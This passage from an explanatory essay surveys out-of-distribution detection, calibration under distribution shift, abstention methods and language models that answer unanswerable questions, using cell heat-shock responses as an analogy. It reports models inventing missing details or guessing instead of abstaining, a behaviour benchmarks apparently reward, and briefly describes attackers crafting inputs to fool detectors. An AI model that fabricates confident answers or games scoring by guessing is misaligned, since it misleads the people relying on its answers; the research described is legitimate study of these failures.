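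Fang and colleagues also proved that learning can be impossible even when familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap, if the detector comes from a family of limited complexity that meets some mild conditions. Roughly, a finite sample leaves gaps, and OOD inputs could lie in any of them. Their positive results cover cases such as a finite set of possible inputs, or OOD images that clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they proved similar limits for the AUROC, which doesn't depend on α or on a threshold. The difficulty therefore goes beyond choosing a threshold.

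Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the standard of success is too strict. Fang and colleagues in effect require one training-set size to be enough for every case in the range. Garov and Chaudhuri let the necessary size depend on the data, which turns several negative results into positive ones. For example, suppose every OOD input is farther than some known distance from every familiar input. A detector that accepts everything within that distance of a training example and flags the rest will never miss an OOD input, and its false alarms will become rarer as the training set grows.

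The office has no such gap, because autumn temperatures fall gradually from those of August. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that a lack of overlap alone is not enough, even under their weaker standard, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Their reply explains why detectors can succeed on clearly different inputs, but it helps little with inputs that differ only slightly.

### Do the scores measure the right thing?

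*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scores don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Distance scores measure whether the input's features are unusual, and probability scores measure whether the model is uncertain which known class the input belongs to. Training doesn't reward a classifier for learning features that would reveal a new class unless they also help separate the known ones.

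To illustrate this, the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. The opposite error, mistaking a familiar input for an unfamiliar one, occurs when a photograph contains several objects and so has several correct labels. The model is uncertain about these photographs, and probability-based scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

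Li and colleagues also reject several proposed remedies. Disagreement within an ensemble shrinks as the models see more familiar data, because the data leave less room for different solutions, and detection can then get worse. Training a model to be uncertain on sample outliers improved detection on most of their tests, but cut accuracy on harmlessly altered images by more than 10 per cent. Estimating how common an input was in training is not enough either. The chance that an input is OOD depends on a ratio:

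how often it occurs in OOD data / how often it occurs in familiar data

Familiar data give only the bottom half of this ratio.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested models that match pictures with written labels. When they added the correct new labels, such as "Denison barb", to the 1,000 familiar ones, the best model missed only 6 per cent of the new set. Its features contained the necessary information, so the overlap that Li and colleagues found between cats and dogs is not inevitable in models with broader training. But nobody knows the correct new labels in advance. When a language model supplied lists of plausible alternatives instead, the miss rate was still 51 per cent.

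Balachandran's results mostly support Li and colleagues. In 19 settings without the memo error, a simple classifier given labelled OOD examples distinguished OOD from in-distribution inputs well, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, but detectors without such examples did not match it. However, a score that measures something other than whether an input is OOD can be useful when the two are usually correlated, as the 1.2 per cent miss rate for plants shows. Li and colleagues' argument is strongest for near-OOD inputs, which can have familiar features even though they belong to a new class.

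Detectors generally do much worse when somebody designs inputs to fool them. An attacker who can compute the score can adjust an input in small steps until it scores as familiar, much as attackers do to change a classifier's answer. Liu and colleagues note that networks can assign arbitrarily high class probabilities to inputs far from the training data, which gives an attacker many options. Using several scores makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can target them all at once.

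Selecting difficult images is a milder test than designing them. ImageNet-O consists of out-of-distribution images that ResNet50 confidently assigned to familiar classes. EVA02-L missed 18 per cent of them with its best detector, so images that fool one model don't always fool another. This offers little protection against an attacker who can test images on the model in use.

### Novelty is not damage

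An alarm might respond to an unusual input, a wrong output or a loss of overall performance. The office model shows how one of these can occur without the others.

| Situation | Unusual input | Wrong output | Loss of overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow glare produces a record light reading, but the temperature estimate is right | Yes | No | No |
| One estimate is badly wrong in an otherwise normal summer | No | Yes | No |
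| The heating comes on while roof readings are still like those of August nights | No | Often | Yes |

OOD scores respond mainly to the situation in the top row. They miss concept shift, in the bottom row, because the inputs look normal. Hodge and colleagues make a related distinction for a car that recognises European road signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the car's designers planned for, while a rare European sign lies within them but may have too few training examples. The model may also fail to learn a sign that its training data included, so a sign can cause an error without being new.

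The alarm can also correctly flag an input as new and still be unhelpful. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors missed more than 95 per cent of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model could still have answered many of them correctly. Flehmig and colleagues note that flagging harmless covariate shift is controversial because it can produce many false alarms. They add that an OOD alert does not by itself reveal the consequences of the new input, and propose also showing a human operator the system's internal workings.

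A detector that flags mistakes on familiar inputs as well as novel inputs is faulty as a novelty detector, but it may be useful as an alarm meant to stop bad answers. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studies classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels. Some of their mistakes on familiar inputs had low confidence and energy scores in the same range as those of OOD inputs, so a threshold for rejecting OOD inputs also removed many mistakes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* warns that calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is not guaranteed under shift.

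An out-of-distribution (OOD) score resembles the RNA thermometer of *E. coli*, which responds to heat whether or not any protein has misfolded. The competition for Hsp70, by contrast, responds to damage relative to repair capacity.

### What could stand in for misfolded protein?

An output that fails a check is perhaps the closest counterpart, because it is a faulty product rather than a sign of harsh conditions. A computer program might fail its tests, or the office model might estimate that a room warmed by 10 °C in a minute. If the check is sound, a failure is direct evidence of an error, regardless of how unusual the input was. But a check finds only the faults it covers. When the heating comes on, the office model's wrong estimates may still be plausible indoor temperatures, so they would all pass.

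Inconsistent answers give weaker but broader evidence. If two models give incompatible answers to 20 per cent of questions, at least one is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10 per cent. Agreement proves much less, because several office models trained on the same summer could all make the same mistake in January. The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of inconsistency. Balachandran tested a detector that switched off parts of a model in 25 different ways and measured how much the model's internal features changed. The detector was not meaningfully better than plain Mahalanobis distance at detecting new classes, but the experiments did not test whether it could detect wrong answers.

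Probe tasks, which are test inputs with known answers, measure performance most directly. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent. If an operator checks 50 recent answers and raises an alarm at six or more errors, the chance of detecting the change is about 78 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm before the change is about 4 per cent. The check would also detect concept shift, because it compares the model's answers with the correct ones.

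The probes have to come from current conditions, though. If the model's parameters don't change, it will normally give the same answers to an old set of questions, however much the world has changed. Old probes can reveal a corrupted file or a harmful update, but detecting a change in the world requires new measurements. The office owner, for example, would need to measure the indoor temperature in January.

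These signals measure damage but not the capacity to repair it. A designer could account for both by tracking the backlog of uncorrected failures. If a system produces 20 failures an hour and its reviewers can correct 100, there is almost no backlog. If they can correct only 15, the backlog grows by five an hour at the same failure rate.

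## Does uncertainty-triggered abstention keep pace with the shift?

An alarm helps only if it changes what the system does. For a model that makes predictions, the simplest change is abstention, which means declining to answer. If abstention worked as a graded response, a model would answer almost all familiar inputs, fewer under mild shift and very few under severe shift. Plotting the share of inputs answered against the severity of the shift would give what pharmacologists call a dose-response curve, with the shift as the dose.

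In selective prediction, a model can abstain instead of answering, and it usually does so when its confidence falls below a threshold. The answer rate (the share of inputs answered) and the error rate among those answers describe how well this works. Each decision is all-or-nothing, but the answer rate can still change smoothly, much as a tissue's response can when its cells have different thresholds.

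### When is an answer worth giving?

C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in 1970. Suppose that an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and abstaining costs *c*. If the model's best answer has a chance *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Answering is therefore cheaper when

1 − *p* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c*

With *c* = 0.2, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.8. Chow's rule sets this threshold by comparing two losses, as the smoke detector principle does.

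The rule uses the true value of *p*, but a model supplies only an estimate. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues note in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) that deep networks often estimate such probabilities badly, but that the rule doesn't need an exact value. At *c* = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so they train classifiers to judge only whether *p* is above the threshold. An error in confidence does harm only when it puts an input on the wrong side of the threshold, but a shift can cause such errors on many inputs at once.

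Suppose that on familiar inputs a model's confidence ranges evenly from 0.7 to 1 and always equals its true chance of being right. With a threshold of 0.8, it abstains on a third of inputs, and its average loss is 0.13. A shift then lowers the chance of being right by 0.3 for every input, so the model should abstain on all of them. Whether it does depends on how far its confidence falls.

| Fall in confidence | Abstention | Error rate among answers | Average cost |
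|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 40% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 35% | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 100% | no answers | 0.20 |

In the middle row, abstention has doubled, so the response is graded. It is still too weak, because abstaining on everything would cost less.

### Does confidence fall as fast as accuracy?

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distorted photographs in 16 ways, each at five intensities, and measured the accuracy and confidence of image classifiers that estimated their uncertainty by different methods. It was the first large comparison of this kind that they knew of. Accuracy fell as the distortions grew, and with every method, confidence matched accuracy less closely.

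One of the methods, temperature scaling, corrects overconfidence by dividing all of a classifier's logits by the same number, which an engineer chooses using held-out familiar data. Dividing the office classifier's logits of 8, 2 and 1 by 2 lowers the probability of its top class from 99.7 per cent to 93 per cent. Temperature scaling worked well for familiar images and small shifts, but the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) grew sharply at larger shifts. On advertising data with scrambled categories, the method made the probabilities worse than no correction.

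Ensembles generally did best. In a text task, only ensembles were consistently more uncertain about shifted text than familiar text. An ensemble of five models gave most of the benefit, and doubling the width of a single network gave none at medium and high shift.

Many newer image classifiers behave differently because they begin underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six types of classifier on 95 distorted versions of ImageNet and two sets of new photographs. For the three newest types, calibration error decreased as the distortions grew. Shift still raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, though less than in older models, and at first this offset the underconfidence. Suppose a model's confidence is 9 points below its accuracy on familiar images. If a shift lowers its accuracy by 9 points more than its confidence, the model will look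 perfectly calibrated at that level of shift, even though its confidence has not kept pace with the drop in accuracy.

Initial underconfidence can therefore act as a safety margin, and recalibrating on familiar data removes it. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of one new classifier, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary images. It increased the error of another, EVA, by 0.034 on the most severely distorted images. Tests on ordinary images alone would not reveal that increase.

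A model's confidence can also drop only slightly when evidence is missing. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini model became only modestly less confident in its answers when it received a third as many frames from each video.

### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction doesn't require trust in a model's own confidence. It uses errors on held-out data to set the width of a prediction interval. The office owner could apply the simplest version, split conformal prediction, in four steps:

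1. Set aside 99 summer hours that the model has not trained on.
2. Compare the model's estimate with a thermometer for each hour, and sort the 99 errors by size.
3. Take the 95th smallest error, which might be 1.2 °C.
4. For each new hour, report the model's estimate plus or minus 1.2 °C.

If the new hour is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, so the interval contains the true temperature 95 per cent of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, though the interval will then be wide.

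The argument requires the new case and the held-out cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change any probabilities. In January the errors might reach 5 °C, but the interval would still be ±1.2 °C because nothing in the method widens it. The guarantee is also an average, so an interval with 95 per cent coverage overall could fail far more often on hot afternoons.

A later version, weighted conformal prediction, allows for covariate shift. It gives each case a weight:

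weight = how often such inputs occur in the new data / how often they occur in the old data

Held-out cases that resemble the new data then count for more. The new input also has a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method has to allow for an arbitrarily large error. If the new input carries more than 5 per cent of the total weight, no finite interval can guarantee 95 per cent coverage, so the method returns an infinite interval, which amounts to abstaining. With 99 held-out cases of weight 1, this happens when the new input's weight exceeds about 5.2. The method therefore abstains when it has too few comparable cases, however confident the model is.

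### Abstention at three levels of shift

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods of producing 95 per cent intervals on seven engineering datasets. At the lowest level, they divided the data at random, so there was no shift. Under soft shift, the new data overlapped with the training data but came mostly from one end of the range, such as hotter days.

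Hard shift took two forms. In five datasets, the new inputs lay entirely outside the training range: older concrete, buildings with more glass, hotter weather at a power plant, and higher speeds for a yacht and a naval vessel. In the other two, the new inputs mostly overlapped with the training range, but their relation to the answer changed. In one, aircraft engines developed a new kind of fault. In the other, an air-quality sensor calibrated in warmer months was used through the winter. The researchers tuned every method on training data only and repeated each test five times.

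The table gives average interval coverage for five of the methods. The last row shows how often the weighted conformal method abstained, and that method's coverage includes only the points it answered.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
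| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Weighted conformal | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Abstention by weighted conformal | 5% | 22% | 85% |

Without shift, the four conformal methods had coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always answer fell to between 0.40 and 0.75. Only the weighted method abstained more as the shift increased, and its coverage stayed close to 0.95 on most of the datasets where it answered anything. It had an advantage over the others because it used the whole batch of new inputs, without their correct answers, to estimate the weights.

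The methods that always answer failed in different ways. Beyond the training range, those built on decision trees repeated their predictions for its edge. For buildings with 40 per cent glazing, two of them predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, which was correct for 25 per cent glazing. The true average at 40 per cent was 25.4. Their prediction intervals were therefore too low, and conformal calibration could not move them.

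A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. With default settings, its intervals covered every point in the naval dataset, but they were twice as wide as the full range of true values, so they were uninformative. The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, but not by enough, as in the middle row of the earlier cost table.

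Under soft shift, coverage in the worst subgroup was 0.05 to 0.10 below the average for most methods. In three datasets the subgroups followed the shift, so the worst was usually the one farthest from the training data. Exchangeability can also fail without any shift. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on individual readings from engines the model had already trained on, instead of whole new engines, coverage fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. Readings from a familiar engine are easier to predict, which made the intervals too narrow for a new one.

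The weighted method's abstention rate followed the lack of comparable data more closely than the growth in error, so the method, like an OOD score, responds to conditions rather than damage. In hot weather at the power plant, typical prediction errors grew only 1.4-fold, but the method abstained on 95 per cent of points. When engines developed the new fault, errors also grew 1.4-fold, but it abstained on 37 per cent.

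Its response also depends on the supply of calibration data. After weighting, some held-out cases count for very little, so researchers calculate an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Under soft shift, the method answered almost everything in the four datasets with an effective sample size of at least 125. On the yacht dataset, where the effective sample size was only 7, it abstained on 76 per cent of points. Even without shift, it abstained on 31 per cent of the yacht points, with an effective sample size of 19. That is the bare minimum, because with 19 equally weighted cases the new input carries 5 per cent of the total weight. Using the true weights instead of estimates did not reduce abstention.

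Frequent abstention did not make the remaining answers safe. The method answered 3 per cent of the older-concrete points, about eight in each test, and its intervals covered 67 per cent of those. It covered 97 per cent of the points it answered for the faulty engines and 95 per cent for the winter sensor, but the relation between inputs and answers had changed in those two datasets, so the guarantee did not apply. The 11 other methods covered 81 per cent of points on average in these two datasets and 46 per cent in the five that required extrapolation, so the changes hardest to detect from the inputs alone were not the most harmful here.

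### Can confidence still separate right answers from wrong ones?

An overconfident model can still rank its right answers above its wrong ones. If its right answers have a confidence of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.95, a threshold of 0.97 separates them. Abstaining on a fixed share of all answers, starting with the least confident, tests this ranking regardless of the overall level of confidence.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this test to 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from everyday photographs, and one, a baseline, from neither. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each, using four sets of satellite and aerial images. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels.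 Cloud covered about a fifth of the picture at the lowest level and all of it at the highest. The table shows average accuracy.

| Corruption | None | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. At the third level of cloud, the calibration error averaged 0.40 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for those trained on everyday photographs, nearly always because of overconfidence. Abstaining on the least confident 10 per cent of answers raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the corruption grew. For a few encoders the gain became slightly negative, meaning the discarded answers were right more often than those kept.

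Part of this decline follows from the fall in accuracy itself. If accuracy is *a*, a perfect confidence ranking would discard only wrong answers and raise accuracy to *a*/0.9, a gain of *a*/9. The largest possible gain is therefore about 9 percentage points at 84 per cent accuracy but less than 2 points at 15 per cent, so the gain at the fifth level of cloud would be tiny even with a perfect ranking.

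Lehmann and colleagues also report how far the error rate exceeds that of a perfect ranking, averaged over all possible answer rates. This excess rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth. A random ranking would have an excess of about −*a* ln *a*, where *a* is accuracy, which gives 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 for the three conditions. The measured excess was therefore roughly a quarter of the random value on clean images, half at the third level and 70 per cent at the fifth. Confidence still helped to predict errors under heavy cloud, but much less than on clean images.

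Three common remedies did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling left the calibration error at the third level of cloud almost unchanged. Ensembles helped somewhat at that level but worsened calibration for one encoder at the fifth. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

The encoders trained on satellite or aerial images may have been overconfident because the corruptions changed their features too little to lower the classifier's confidence. Their features for clean and corrupted images were more similar than those of the other encoders, and their confidence hardly varied with how far an image's features had moved. But the evidence is correlational, and Panopticon, whose features were similarly stable, was the least prone to this kind of confident error. The corruptions were also synthetic,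 so real cloud might have a different effect.

### When hardly any answer is right

Even a good ranking of answers by uncertainty can't help much when almost all the answers are wrong. Zheng, Li and colleagues trained small language models to find the names of people, organisations and places in American financial filings (*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, 2026). They tested the models on more filings, on financial news (a near shift) and on general tweets (a far shift). They counted a sentence as wrong if the model made any mistake in it.

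The model with half a billion parameters made a mistake in 34.3 per cent of the sentences from filings. When it answered only the 40 per cent in which it was most confident, its error rate fell below 2 per cent. On news, abstention reduced the error rate from 58.8 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent, but only when the model answered a small share of the sentences. It made a mistake in about 95 per cent of the tweets, and no measure of confidence separated out a usefully large group that it got right.

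A filter of constant quality, such as one that keeps half of the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, would produce much the same pattern.

| Text | Right before filtering | Answer rate | Right among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 66% | 35% | 95% |
| News | 41% | 24% | 88% |
| Tweets | 5% | 7% | 34% |

The filter abstains on 93 per cent of tweets, but two thirds of the remaining answers are still wrong. At this level of accuracy, even a perfect filter would have to abstain on 95 per cent of tweets to prevent wrong answers.

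The real measures of confidence also got worse on tweets. The probability of the model's whole output detected mistakes in filings best, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its AUROC fell to 0.63 on tweets. The model wrote its answers in a fixed format full of brackets and labels, which it predicted with near certainty whatever the text. Its average confidence by this measure stayed above 0.9 on tweets even when the answer was wrong, so Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 would have rejected few of the wrong answers. The AUROC for the probability of the extracted name alone fell less, from 0.80 on filings to 0.72 on tweets.

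The researchers also had the model label the names in each sentence five more times and counted how often it repeated each name. Under both shifts, the names it repeated most often were less reliable than some it repeated less often. The model tended to label any prominent capitalised word as a name, and repeating the question did not reveal this bias. A model three times as large still made a mistake in 86 per cent of tweets. Both models are tiny by current standards, and Zheng, Li and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would do better. They propose checking for severe shift before using the model's confidence, and sending severely shifted inputs directly to a person, but they did not build a detector for such shift.

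Image segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a category, gives a clearer example of uncertainty still tending to rank errors above correct predictions after a shift, though less reliably. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports that strong noise and blur reduced a model's accuracy score from 0.764 to 0.186, while the AUROC for detecting its errors fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. Deferring uncertain pixels to someone else still helped little, because most pixels were wrong.

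Abstention helps more under milder shifts, though less than on familiar data. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, trained a classifier to tell simple sentences from complex ones. Abstaining on the most uncertain 10 per cent raised its score from 0.81 to 0.85 on familiar text. On other sources and languages, the gains were smaller and less stable, and abstaining based on some distance-based uncertainty measures lowered the score. Methods that averaged many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off, held up comparatively well.

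In theory, too, the worst case leads to near-total abstention. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about the problem's structure or the freedom to abstain. Some methods can reject an entire batch of new data. Without such assumptions, a model that always answers cannot have a guarantee, however well calibrated it is.

### The cell's response under extreme stress

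The heat shock response in yeast also rises with the dose and then fails, as protein production shuts down above 39 °C. *Preserve or destroy* links this shutdown to stress granules, clusters of RNA and protein that form in the overheated cell. Grousl, Ivanov and colleagues (2013) found in *Heat Shock-Induced Accumulation of Translation Elongation and Termination Factors* that the granules also hold parts of the machinery that extends and finishes new protein chains. Some of these parts had already clustered at 42 °C.

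A yeast cell whose heat shock response is failing has also stopped making most proteins. An overconfident model has no such shutdown, because its confidence stays high under severe shift and it keeps answering. A separate shift detector that blocks the model's output would imitate the cell's shutdown more closely than a lower confidence threshold would.

The shutdown is reversible if the cell survives. *Promiscuous interactions and protein disaggregases determine the material state* reports that yeast cells resumed dividing once their stress granules dissolved, even though they still contained clumps of misfolded protein. A model using weighted conformal prediction can likewise resume answering when its inputs return to the familiar range. If the shift is permanent, however, abstention does not remove its cause. The heat shock response adds chaperones that help end the stress, but a model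 that only abstains will keep abstaining until somebody supplies new labelled data.

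## Do language models abstain when they should?

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", pointing out a false assumption or asking for missing information. Many models seldom do so, even when a question has no answer.

### Signs of uncertainty

The most direct signal of uncertainty is the probability the model gave each token of its answer. A low average suggests uncertainty, but the average also depends on wording. Different phrasings of the same fact split the probability between them, and fixed formatting can raise the average, as it did when small models labelled names in tweets. Researchers can also ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, or ask it whether its own answer is true and record the probability it gives to "true".

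Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Software asks the question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Those answers form three equally common groups, so their entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, whereas three matching answers would have an entropy of zero. Matching answers can still be wrong if the model has a consistent bias.

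A probe uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It is often a very simple classifier:

estimated probability = σ(θ · *x*)

Here *x* is a list of activations, θ is a list of weights that researchers fit to labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Depending on the labels, the probe can estimate whether an answer is right or whether a question has an answer.

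Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared several of these signals on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They withheld each model's least confident answers. Of the withheld answers, 59 per cent were wrong when they measured confidence by token probabilities and 85 per cent when they used semantic entropy, so semantic entropy withheld far fewer correct answers.

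### A gap in knowledge is not always a shift

A question can be beyond a model's knowledge without being unusual. A question about an obscure person's birthday looks like thousands of others in the training data, so an OOD detector is unlikely to flag it. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

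"Why Language Models Hallucinate" lists distribution shift as a separate cause of error. Its example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The answer is easy, but the wording may be rare in the training data and can cause some models to answer incorrectly.

The two problems overlap when the world changes after training. A question about who holds a public office may be worded the same as before but have a new answer, which is called concept shift. Other questions can't be answered by anyone. For example, if a vet prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, the dog's dose can't be calculated without its weight.

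### AbstentionBench and later tests

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembled 20 datasets that include questions a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false assumption, and others leave out necessary details. The researchers created more questions of this last kind by deleting the background facts from maths and science problems, leaving only the final question. They tested 20 models and measured how often each one abstained when it should have. Another language model judged the responses, with 88 per cent accuracy on a sample that people had labelled.

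Abstention ranged from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on a medical one. It differed very little between Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The researchers also compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average, although they solved more of the answerable problems. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate still, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse.

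That 24 per cent comes from only two open models. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. Both ordinary and reasoning models did better with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described when to abstain.

Some newer models show the same pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports a test of six models on 6,069 robot instructions, each with a picture. The models abstained 41 per cent of the time when an instruction mentioned a missing object, but only 2.6 per cent when it was unclear which object the instruction referred to. Within OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, higher reasoning settings reduced abstention, and model size made little difference.

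### The most accurate models are not the ones that guess least

A different kind of test uses questions that all have answers, but are hard enough that every model will fail on some. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 factual questions on 42 subjects, including law, health and software. Models have to answer without searching the web. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then counts the correct answers (*c*), partly correct answers (*p*), incorrect answers (*i*) and abstentions (*a*):

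net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood, and the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. In the net score, each wrong answer cancels out a correct one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have ranked fourth.

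The current version dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, as the most accurate model, with 79 per cent of questions right and a net score of 67. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8 per cent.

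Fable's other figures imply a hallucination rate of about 57 per cent. It failed to get 21 per cent of questions right and answered about 12 per cent (79 − 67) wrongly, which gives a rate of 12/21. The table compares Fable with a hypothetical model that knows little but rarely guesses.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Imaginary cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 20 |
| Wrong | 12 | 6 |
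| Partly right or no answer | 9 | 74 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 8% |
| Net score | 67 | 14 |
| Errors among right and wrong answers | 13% | 23% |

Fable's answers are more likely to be right, but when Fable doesn't know the answer, it is much more likely to give a false one. The hallucination rate is closer to a measure of a stress response, because it describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. The error rate among answers matters more to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

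### Detecting the problem and answering anyway

Some models contain a usable signal that a question is unanswerable but still answer it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models maths problems with missing or contradictory information. The prompt explicitly allowed the answer "I don't know", but the smallest models abstained on only about a fifth of the problems, and the best on about half. In some failures, the model invented details, such as a delivery charge the problem never mentioned. In others, it kept reasoning until it ran out of space.

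The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of space, it could correctly answer "I don't know" at one of these stops. Probes also separated answerable from unanswerable problems, and most were more than 80 per cent accurate by the end of the reasoning.

A probe can find information that the model itself does not use, so its accuracy alone does not show that the model "knew". Steering each model towards abstaining when the probe's signal was strong enough gave a stronger result. One model's abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 17 to 61 per cent, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 62 to 61 per cent.

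Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the point at which the signal gets lost. For ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they calculated a margin just before the first token of the response:

margin = highest logit for a token that starts an answer − highest logit for a token that starts an abstention

A positive margin favours answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did 98 per cent of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27 per cent of them.

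Because the margin is nearly a sum of contributions from the model's parts, the researchers could trace where it came from. Parts that favoured answering acted early, and parts that favoured abstaining acted later and often failed to reverse their effect. Weakness may not fully explain this failure, because amplifying the abstaining parts a thousandfold hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models attempted. Decisions made by a small separate network using the activations of all these parts were right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the margin.

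In these models, the sensor works better than the response. Adult roundworms have a similar fault. Their Hsf1 works, but their heat shock response is weak.

### Do tests reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because guessing improves their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods, which favours methods that produce guessing.

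They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so the exam instruction applies Chow's rule. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points and the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure.

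There is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on a set of factual questions, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of them wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. They also tested a safeguard on four models, making each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With one point deducted for each error, however, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

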